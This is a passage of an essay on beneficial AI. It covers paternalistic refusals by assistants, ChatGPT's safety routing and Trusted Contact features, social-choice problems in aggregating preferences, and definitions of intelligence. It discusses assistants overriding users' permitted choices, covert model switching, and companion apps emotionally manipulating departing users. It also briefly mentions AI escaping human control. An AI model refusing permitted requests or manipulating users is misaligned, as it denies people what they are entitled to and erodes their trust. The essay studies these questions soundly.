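*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) suggests a similar procedure for systems that manage data from people's brains. It recommends that the system warn a user who wants to share such data with an untrustworthy company, and then proceed if the user shows real understanding. This seems a good default, but much depends on how the system tests understanding. If it treats every choice it advises against as a sign of confusion, soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism.

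Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* instead distinguishes judging someone's choice mistaken by her own values from judging it mistaken by a standard she doesn't share. An assistant makes the first kind of judgement if it refuses Alice the burger because she wants to be healthy, and the second if it refuses on the grounds that burgers are vulgar.

Even people who accept some paternalism usually think interference is justified only if the risk is serious, the interference has a good chance of preventing the harm, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no less restrictive method would work. The risk from eating a single burger is rarely serious enough.

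### Mill's argument and its critics

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society may use force against an adult only to protect other people, and that the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He thinks people care more about their own lives than almost anyone else does, and know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. Mill considers his strongest argument to be that when the public interferes in purely personal matters, it will probably do so wrongly. He still encourages people to advise each other, even uninvited, as long as they leave the final decision to the person concerned.

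Mill considers the objection that nobody's conduct is purely personal, since a man who ruins himself may ruin his family too. He replies that we may then punish the man for failing his family, but not for the extravagance that led to it, just as we may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty but not simply for being drunk. He also asks why we should protect children but not adults who are equally bad at governing themselves. He answers that society had their whole childhood to educate them. This is not very convincing, because pupils aren't to blame for a bad education, and people who had a good one can still become addicts.

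In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which creates a presumption against it but can't rule it out in every case. An AI assistant that remembers all of Alice's meals and how she felt afterwards may sometimes predict the effects of a burger better than she can, which weakens Mill's argument that people know their own interests best. But the assistant's makers may care more about sales than about her, and if they give it a mistaken rule, it will apply that rule to millions of people. This makes Mill's warning about general assumptions more important.

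The other argument appeals to the value of free choice itself. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes a version in which people have a right of autonomy that paternalism violates, whatever the consequences. But someone who values free choice may want to protect people's ability to go on choosing. Even Mill thought that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) summarises Dworkin as allowing restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life.

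The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1963 that Mill imagined a typical adult as someone with fairly settled desires. The objection fits Alice well, but it doesn't show that someone else should choose for her. The lawyer Thaddeus Pope notes that many more philosophers have endorsed hard paternalism on grounds of beneficence than have carefully defended it.

Refusing people things for their own good may also fail in practice. Mill expected independent people to rebel, and *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on chatbots and vulnerable users, warns that overly restrictive replies encourage people to leave or find a way round them. If Alice's assistant nags her too much, she may use another one.

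### Binding your later self

Alice's first request complicates this, because she asked the assistant to override her. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a "Ulysses contract". A patient with bipolar disorder might agree, while well, that her doctors should treat her during a manic episode even if she then refuses.

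A soft paternalist can accept such a contract if the illness makes the later refusal less than voluntary. But Alice may be as lucid when she asks for her burger as she was when she asked the assistant to refuse. If so, both requests are informed choices, and the assistant has to override one of them.

Mill's view of slavery suggests that people shouldn't be able to bind themselves so completely that nothing they decide later counts. But a commitment that Alice can cancel instantly hardly binds her. One compromise is to let her cancel whenever she likes but have the cancellation take effect after 48 hours. A craving that lasts an hour then won't undo her plan, but a change of mind that lasts a week will. The assistant doesn't have to decide which request expresses the real Alice, though somebody has to choose the length of the delay.

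### What a person is able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an approach that allows for both beneficence and choice. They assess how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat if she wanted to. Sen uses *functioning* for something a person actually does or is, and *capability* for her real freedom to achieve it. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) explains that people may leave such freedoms unused. Nussbaum connects the most important capabilities with human dignity, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as holding that taking any of them away violates that dignity.

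London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this approach into a formal model of when a machine helps someone. A person has resources x (including information), personal characteristics c, such as strength and skills, and social conditions s, such as roads and customs. If she uses her resources in a certain way, f, she gets a combination of functionings

b = f(x; s, c).

For example, reading a library book requires a library she can reach, eyesight and the ability to read. The model then defines three sets:

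- **Q, her freedom:** every combination of functionings she could achieve.
- **Q\*, her real freedom:** the combinations in Q that keep her at or above a minimum level, θ, of each basic capability, such as bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others.
- **M, her maximal lives:** the combinations in Q that no other available combination beats by her own considered values, v.

One life beats another for Alice if it meets each of her goals at least as well and at least one of them better. Suppose her goals are health and enjoyment. She rates burgers whenever she likes at (3, 9), healthy food with a burger on Fridays at (7, 8), healthy food only at (8, 4), and cheap ready meals at (3, 5). Eating burgers whenever she likes beats eating ready meals, because it is equally healthy and more enjoyable. No option beats any of the other three, so all three are maximal, and the model doesn't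 rank them against each other.

London and Heidari give two conditions that any interaction must meet to be morally permissible:

1. If the person had some real freedom before, she still has some afterwards (Q\* doesn't become empty).
2. For every one of her maximal lives, she can still live that life or one at least as good by each of her goals.

If an assistant made healthy food Alice's only option, she could still function above every minimum, so the first condition would hold. But the second would fail, because (8, 4) gives her less enjoyment than the (7, 8) she had before.

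An interaction that meets these conditions may still do nothing useful. A smart speaker that plays music on command adds a small convenience, which London and Heidari call a weak benefit. London told Carnegie Mellon University that the first functions of Amazon's Alexa turned out not to be very useful to people. He and Heidari describe two ways of benefiting someone meaningfully, either of which is enough:

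- The system improves her real freedom, for instance by helping rescuers find her in a collapsed building.
- It improves her maximal lives, by adding something better by her own values without leaving her worse off by them in other ways. A meal planner might do this for an older woman who loves cooking but has started to forget what she has bought.

If Alice's assistant found a healthier burger that she rated at (8, 9), it would benefit her in the second way. This would be true even if the assistant removed all her other options, because (8, 9) is at least as good as each of them on both goals. This is an odd result for a theory of freedom. Alice can avoid it by including choosing for herself as one of her goals, but the model gives less protection to someone who doesn't especially value choice.

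### Five ways to go wrong

London and Heidari use the same conditions to explain several familiar wrongs.

| Wrong | What happens | How it breaks the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone restricts a person's options for her own good, without adequate justification | Condition 2 if the options matter to her plans, condition 1 if she loses a basic capability |
| Coercion | Someone uses force, or threatens to make her worse off, without a right to do so | Almost always condition 2, and often condition 1, since threats tend to involve life or health |
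| Deception | Someone controls her information so that an option seems unavailable or worse than it is | Condition 2 if she loses a way of pursuing her goals, condition 1 if she loses a basic capability such as control over her surroundings |
| Exploitation | Someone steers her for another party's material gain | Condition 2 when it works by force or deceit, and condition 1 when it is merely unfair |
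| Domination | Someone has enough power over her to make her serve his goals, whatever hers are | Condition 2 when it changes how she pursues her plans, condition 1 when it affects a basic capability |

These wrongs can overlap. A son who puts a monitor in his mother's home against her will acts paternalistically, and he may coerce her too if he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it.

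London and Heidari's account of exploitation is the least convincing part of their view. Someone may freely accept an unfair offer, knowing all the facts. They say that unfair treatment puts her below the minimum for affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal. But if the offer only adds an option, her other options remain, so Q\* can't become empty. They would have to say that unfair treatment lowers her standing in every life open to her, even if she turns the offer down.

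London and Heidari's model also offers little guidance on small wrongs. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies from companion apps to users who were saying goodbye. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others ignored the goodbye. A language model played the users, so the replies show how the apps behave, not how people would react. Keeping someone online for five more minutes probably doesn't affect their life plans, so such a reply may not violate either condition. London and Heidari accept that coercion and deception can occur over trivial matters. A habit of staying up late with the app would be more serious, but their model covers one interaction at a time, not the effects of many.

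The mathematical model defines which sets of options must survive an interaction. People must judge what the minimum levels and a person's considered values are, how long a period to consider, and whose interests come first. The model assumes that the person is a competent adult whose values stay fixed, and it is not meant for developers to automate.

### May the assistant refuse Alice's burger?

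London and Heidari illustrate justified paternalism with two friends on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and the other drags him off it. This is justified because it passes four tests, the first three of which come from the philosopher Alan Goldman:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose if he were informed and thought about it.
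2. The person is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice.
3. The helper can't tell him in time.
4. The interference does no more harm than the mistake would.

Alice's assistant would usually fail the third test, because it is already talking to her and can remind her if she has forgotten that a dish is bad for her. If she already knows, the assistant fails the second test as well. By these standards, a chatbot is seldom justified in refusing to help for the user's own good.

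Yet London and Heidari also approve of software that stops people from sending emails when drunk. This software may not meet the second or third test, since a drunk person can know all the relevant facts. London and Heidari say it is justified because the user set it up, it blocks specific behaviour the user could predict, and its restrictions are limited in duration and extent. Alice set up her own restriction and named the behaviour, but she asked the assistant to refuse *any* future request, with no end date. The assistant would have better authority to refuse for one evening, or until her next check-up, and then ask whether she wants to continue.

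How much the refusal matters also depends on whether she can get the burgers another way. If she can phone the restaurant herself, she loses little freedom and both conditions hold. If the assistant controls her bank card and blocks her other delivery apps, she may lose her Friday burgers, and the second condition fails.

London and Heidari would distinguish Alice's considered values from a passing desire. This distinction helps if her request for fast food is only a craving, but she may have reconsidered how much health matters to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to nudging people towards values they supposedly already hold. What a competent, informed person chooses is usually our best evidence of what she values now. The assistant should therefore be slow to conclude that Alice's first request, rather than her request for fast food, reflects her considered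 values.

### Two chatbot safeguards

In September 2025 OpenAI started testing a system that moved emotional or sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model part-way through. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that this model would handle them with extra care and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users couldn't turn this off and that it wasn't very clear when a switch had happened. The blog post *AI Craziness* accepts that OpenAI meant well but criticises it for not being open about the switching.

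This looks like unjustified paternalism, at least towards adults who knew which model they wanted, because OpenAI could easily have told them about each switch. Whether it violated London and Heidari's second condition depends on the user. Most people's life plans don't involve a particular language model, but some users had become very attached to the older one.

In May 2026, OpenAI took a different approach by letting adults choose someone, such as a friend, for the company to alert in a crisis (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If its software detects that a user may be at serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree that the risk may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message without transcripts. The user can remove the contact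 at any time.

This is close to a Ulysses contract, since the alert may go out when the user no longer wants it. It fits London and Heidari's requirements for self-binding fairly well, because the user sets it up in advance, for a specific danger, and OpenAI shares very little information. If it works, it also better protects a basic capability, staying alive. But a false alarm could embarrass someone or strain a friendship, and the user can remove the contact in the middle of a crisis, so they aren't firmly bound.

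Requiring people to sign up in advance protects their autonomy but excludes many who might benefit. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Yet the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it. In focus groups, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts said they would like to choose a contact "while they were thinking clearly". Offering everyone the choice at sign-up would help more people without overriding anyone's wishes.

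OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures, and adoption figures wouldn't show whether the alerts help people. Spector-Bagdady and London's argument about medical AI implies that OpenAI would need evidence that the alerts help, even though everyone who uses the feature has agreed to it.

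## Whose benefit counts, and how should different people's benefits be combined?

What Alice eats mostly affects Alice, so the designers of her assistant can focus on what is good for her. A system that allocates kidneys, or one that answers questions for a billion users, affects many people whose interests conflict. If its makers promise it will be "beneficial to humanity", they still have to decide whose benefit counts, how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and when the gain justifies the loss.

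One possible objective is a weighted sum like the one Pettigrew used to combine one person's selves, except that each utility measures how well things go for a different individual. Leaving someone out is then the same as giving them a weight of zero.

### Who is included?

Suppose an AI system decides whether a region should pump extra water from an aquifer. Its designers start with the people who live there now and then add other groups one at a time, each with a weight of 1. (The numbers are invented.)

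| Group added | Effect of pumping | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Present residents | 1 million people gain 3 each | +3 million |
| Future residents | 4 million people lose 1 each | −1 million |
| Fish in a lake that the water would fill | 20 million fish gain 0.1 each | +1 million |
| AI systems that would lose their cooling water | 50 million systems lose 1 each, if they have interests at all (probability 4 per cent) | −1 million |

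The best decision changes with every group they add.

A poisoned well harms a child just as much if she is born a century from now, which is a reason to count future people. But they have no preferences yet for a machine to learn, and our choices partly determine how many of them there will be. If the designers add up everyone's well-being, a policy can score higher just by causing more people to exist. Suppose ten people have lives worth 8 each, and an eleventh would have a life worth 7. Adding her raises the total from 80 to 87 but lowers the average from 8 to about 7.9, so an objective that uses the average counts her existence as a loss even if she is very happy. The designers could instead count only people who will exist whatever the system does, but this would eventually exclude nearly everyone, because large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children.

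The philosopher Jeff Sebo told the Prindle Institute (2025) that a being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, as his dog does, unlike his possessions. In an interview with Jacobsen, he defines human exceptionalism as the assumption that humans always matter most and should always take priority. An objective based on human preferences goes further than human exceptionalism, because animals count only as far as people care about them. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) mention the alternative of using the preferences of all moral patients, meaning all beings with moral standing.

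They also discuss a reason to distrust our preference for our own species. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If natural selection made us favour humans whether or not they matter more, we may also lack a good reason to favour them. However, natural selection presumably also shaped our love for our children, and some philosophers reject such arguments because they would undermine too many of our beliefs.

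AI systems may raise the same question. The report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a non-negligible chance that some of them will be moral patients in the near future, according to a summary in Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*. Counting them would create a problem that counting animals does not, because a company can copy an AI system cheaply and choose its preferences. If every copy counted as much as a person, whoever made the most copies could control the objective. This is a reason to be careful about how we count them, but not to ignore their suffering if they can suffer.

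### Three residents and one budget

Even when everyone agrees on whose interests count, there are different ways to combine them. Suppose a town has three residents and can afford one project. The scores show how well each resident's life would go.

| | Alice | Ravi | Nina | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic for Alice's condition | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Flood defences | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
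| Community garden | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 3 |

A system that maximises total benefit builds the clinic. One that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible builds the flood defences. One that follows majority rule chooses the garden, because Ravi and Nina prefer it to both alternatives. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method for building objectives other than total benefit into AI systems, so designers don't have to maximise the total just because that is easy to program.

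The first two rules depend on comparisons between people. If we halve Alice's numbers, they still represent the same preferences, but the totals become 9, 10 and 11.5, and the garden wins. If we instead add 5 to each of her original numbers, the clinic still has the highest total, but the lowest scores become 1, 4 and 5, so the garden now wins under the rule that favours the worst-off person. We therefore have to know whether a gain of 1 means as much for Alice as for Ravi to use the total, and who is worst off to use the other rule. Majority rule requires neither comparison, but it doesn't account for how much more the clinic would matter to Alice than the garden would to her neighbours.

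### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn people's individual rankings into one ranking for society. He proved that if there are at least three options and at least two people, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.
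3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. How society ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.

Majority rule fails the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three voters who rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

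The economist John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences about risky options, and society's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and prefers one whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant.

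Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his procedures use only people's rankings. Harsanyi's theorem compares people through the weights given to their utilities, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers things does not avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare these strengths between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way to avoid that result.

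Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, though. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) notes that the weights depend on the scale we choose for each person's utility. Halving Alice's weight would have the same effect as halving her numbers, so a town that built the garden could satisfy the theorem as well as one that built the clinic. The paper also explains Sen's objection that these utilities may not measure welfare at all. If Ravi would rather have £500 for certain than a coin flip for £1,000, his utility function has to rise more between £0 and £500 than between £500 and £1,000. That may be only because he dislikes risk, not because the first £500 would do him more good than the second.

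A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to AI and concludes that designers should probably give up any separate term for equality. An example from the economist Peter Diamond makes this harder to accept. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, which would be worth 1 to either. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula gives the same value to choosing the first patient and to flipping a coin, since 1 + 0 = 1 and the coin flip's expected value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Many people think the coin flip is fairer, which gives them a reason to doubt that society's preferences should meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

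The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities. Suppose a new road will send shoppers either to Ravi's shop or to Nina's. The owner who gets the shoppers will gain 10 and the other will lose 12. Each is 90 per cent sure of getting them, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8, and both want the road. But the total will be 10 − 12 = −2 whatever happens. A system that respects their agreement has to build the road, even though it is certain to do more harm than good by the system's own measure. Mongin and Pivato prove more generally that when two people differ in both their beliefs and their values, society cannot respect all their agreements and also maximise expected utility using a single set of probabilities. In this case it seems better to overrule Ravi and Nina, since they agree only because at least one of them is wrong about where the shoppers will go.

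### Malicious and mistaken preferences

Suppose twenty people would each gain 1 from watching a man being humiliated, and he would lose 10. The total is 20 − 10 = 10, so a system that maximises it would humiliate him. Dale and Saad cite the existence of sadists as one reason to doubt that AI systems should aim at human preferences. Harsanyi, although a utilitarian, excluded preferences based on malice, envy and resentment, which in this case would leave only the man's loss of 10. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

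A mistaken preference needs a different remedy from a sadistic one. If Nina opposes the flood defences only because she believes the river can't flood, a system could tell her the facts or estimate what she would want if she knew them. A sadist may know all the facts and still want to see someone suffer. On a hedonist or desire theory, watching might even be good for him. We can accept this and still deny that his enjoyment should count when we decide what to do to somebody else.

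It is hard to write a rule that excludes only malicious preferences. If designers excluded every preference about other people, they would also exclude a father's hope that his daughter will recover. If they excluded only hostile preferences, they would have to decide whether a victim's wish to see her attacker punished is hostile. The system would also need to know people's motives, since two residents may vote against a refugee hostel, one because he hates refugees and the other because she worries about noise.

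### One model for everyone, or one each

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings already combine people's preferences. They usually ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a score to each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this method ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does, by how often each would win against a randomly chosen alternative.

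Suppose 60 per cent of raters like a direct answer best, then one with caveats, then an evasive one. The other 40 per cent like the answer with caveats best, then the evasive one, then the direct one. The direct answer beats each alternative 60 per cent of the time, so it averages 60 per cent. The answer with caveats gets 40 per cent against the direct answer and 100 per cent against the evasive one, so it averages 70 per cent. Training therefore favours the answer with caveats, although most raters prefer the direct one. If the evasive answer had not been in the data, the direct answer would have won by 60 to 40. This violates Arrow's fourth condition, because the result changes even though no rater has changed their mind about the other two answers.

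Adding rewordings of an answer can also change the result. If we add three near-copies of the direct answer, and raters split evenly between the versions, each version scores (3 × 50 + 60 + 60) ÷ 5 = 54 and the answer with caveats scores (4 × 40 + 100) ÷ 5 = 52. The direct answer now wins because the data contain more versions of it. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda rule tends to favour answers that hardly anyone strongly objects to, which critics consider a bias towards blandness.

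The next stage of training can make a small majority count for much more. Suppose the only options are the direct answer and the one with caveats, and the model is at first equally likely to give either. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the direct answer, the model gives it 60 per cent of the time when training pushes towards high scores with a strength of 1. This rises to 88 per cent at a strength of 5 and 98 per cent at a strength of 10, where the 40 per cent of raters who wanted caveats hardly ever get them.

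In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop optimising for an "average user" who may not exist. She argues that if a chatbot learned what each person wanted, users with minority tastes would get better answers and nobody else would get worse ones. She cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15 to 30 per cent better than others. She answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn by saying that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that systems should model the others as depending on context.

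Others object that a system with a detailed profile of someone can manipulate them, confine them to views they already hold, or keep their values from developing. Gârbacea takes these risks seriously but argues that a single model for everyone also pushes people towards the same opinions. Under the limits she proposes, developers could freely personalise tone, length and technical level, would need safeguards for topics that involve people's values, and should keep factual accuracy and protections for third parties the same for everyone.

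This seems right for tone, where each user can have a different answer without making the others worse off. It doesn't help the three residents, who have to share one budget, or two patients who need the same kidney. People also disagree about where to set the limits. One user may consider a blunt answer about a religion harmless, while another thinks it hurts believers. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can challenge, as legal systems do, so she still needs an account of fair collective decisions.

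### Fair terms among people who disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. He draws on John Rawls, who thought that citizens who disagree about religion and the good life could still agree on fair terms for living together. Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different traditions already support for their own reasons, perhaps including human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. A third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure, where Arrow's problem arises again.

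The veil does not lead everyone to the same principle either. Harsanyi had a similar idea before Rawls, but he assumed that you would have an equal chance of being each person. In the town with three residents, this favours the clinic, which has an expected score of 15 ÷ 3 = 5, compared with 4 for the flood defences and about 4.3 for the garden. Rawls rejected the use of probabilities here and thought that people would protect themselves against the worst position, which favours the flood defences. So the designers still have to decide how people behind the veil should treat risk.

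Another difficulty is that fish and people who don't exist yet cannot negotiate. We could suppose that the people behind the veil might turn out to be fish, but we would first have to decide that fish count. Dale and Saad warn that humanity has a poor moral record, and people can agree on terms that are fair to each other but terrible for everyone else.

Someone who is certain that their own morality is correct may also see no reason to compromise. Gabriel can answer that such a person would not want others to impose a different morality on them. This is a good reply to people who do not know who will control the technology, but it gives a company that already controls it less reason to compromise.

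### The dispute over utilitarians in AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that many people in such companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which he considers dangerous. This is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AI systems could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, this view would favour giving them the electricity. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest.

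Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the employees he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about gambles that risk it. Suppose one policy guarantees human survival and has a value of 100, while another has a 50 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 50 per cent chance of a vast, happy AI civilisation, worth 1,000. The second has an expected value of 500, so a total utilitarian who believed these numbers should choose it.

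Utilitarians have several replies. A privileged group's dislike of impartiality's conclusions does not refute it, since impartiality also required slave owners to count the people they enslaved. Utilitarians also have strong practical reasons to protect humanity. AI systems may feel nothing, or may mostly suffer, and one that escaped human control might not promote anybody's well-being. Extinction would also be permanent, while people who survive can still decide later to share resources with AI. The compromise's 0.01 per cent share would be a hundred times as large as today's whole economy if the economy grew a millionfold.

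These replies show that a utilitarian can consistently oppose replacing humans. But the replies depend on facts that could change. If AI systems turned out to be reliably and enormously happy, total utilitarianism would favour them over humans. Hendrycks is right about that implication, but his evidence that it threatens us now is weaker. He relies partly on marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's staff with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

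He prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which each person should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected with. This fits how most parents feel about their children. It is less clear how the theory would work as the objective of a system that serves everyone, because the weights depend on whose connections we use. If we used the connections of a company's staff, the system would favour their families.

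In the same month, US officials were attacking effective altruism for almost the opposite reason. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration associates the movement with exaggerated fears of extinction and with calls to regulate AI. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) renewed Hendrycks's line of criticism, arguing that the movement was too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. A year earlier, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had proposed a broader mission in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He wants the movement to help the transition to a society with AGI go well, including by working on the welfare and character of AI systems.

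Hendrycks also objects that a small group should not impose values that most of the public rejects, which applies even if utilitarianism is true. Gabriel's approach supports this objection. But Hendrycks also suggests that the US government might block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, and that is hard to defend as a fair arrangement among people who disagree. A rule against letting any small group choose the values of powerful AI systems would meet his objection without singling out one moral view, and it would apply to Eigenists too.

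## How should intelligence be defined?

Who chooses a system's values matters more if the system is very capable, and people usually call such systems intelligent. Russell defines something as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. This leaves open which objectives we should test it on and whether it matters how it achieves them. Rival definitions differ on these points and can produce opposite rankings of the same machines.

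### Judging by behaviour

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges often guess wrong. As Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Turing offered this game as a substitute for asking whether machines can think, a question that was hard to define.

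The philosopher Ned Block objected to Turing's test in 1981 with an imaginary machine. Its builders fill a table with a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at every point in a conversation of limited length, and the machine looks up its replies there. It passes the test, but it seems to have no intelligence of its own. If the judge could choose among 1,000 messages at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. But the machine only has to be possible in principle to suggest that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour.

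The objection is a good one against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it is weaker against treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Real computers are far too small to hold Block's table, so a computer that keeps giving sensible replies to new questions must be using a process that needs less storage.

### Reward across many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) extends the behavioural approach well beyond conversation. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change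 its guess.

Their measure adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

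Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward people for using it. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, we answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. One can think that simple explanations are worth trying first and still doubt that success in simple worlds should count for so much.

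The formula gives sensible results in some familiar cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher because it can earn some reward in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, however, because no program can compute K for every environment.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0.

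A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23
B: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.031 × 1.0 ≈ 0.16

A is therefore more intelligent by this measure. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which is set by the choice of reference machine. On another machine, the first environment might have a complexity of 5 and the second 2. The same two agents would then rank in the opposite order, with A scoring 0.031 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05 and B scoring 0.031 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 ≈ 0.27.

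### How much does the reference machine matter?

Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity: the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Three extra bits are negligible for a program a million bits long. But in the example, a three-bit difference multiplied or divided each weight by eight, and the short programs most affected by such differences also have most of the weight.

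Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an agent's intelligence score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Suppose the machine puts 99.9 per cent of the total weight on a single environment, where going left first earns the maximum reward forever and any other first action earns nothing. Any agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999 and all the others score below 0.001, whatever else they can do. More generally, for any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. Some reference machines also give almost zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the top score on the machine it was designed for.

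Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For each agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternative. We therefore can't avoid the weights by ranking agents' intelligence this way.

We could also exclude contrived machines, such as the ones in these proofs. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard. They conclude that the theory behind AIXI is relative to the choice of machine. The measure is still useful, because researchers can agree on a machine and compare agents on it. But the mathematics has not removed the need to decide which environments matter, and a designer might do better to decide that openly.

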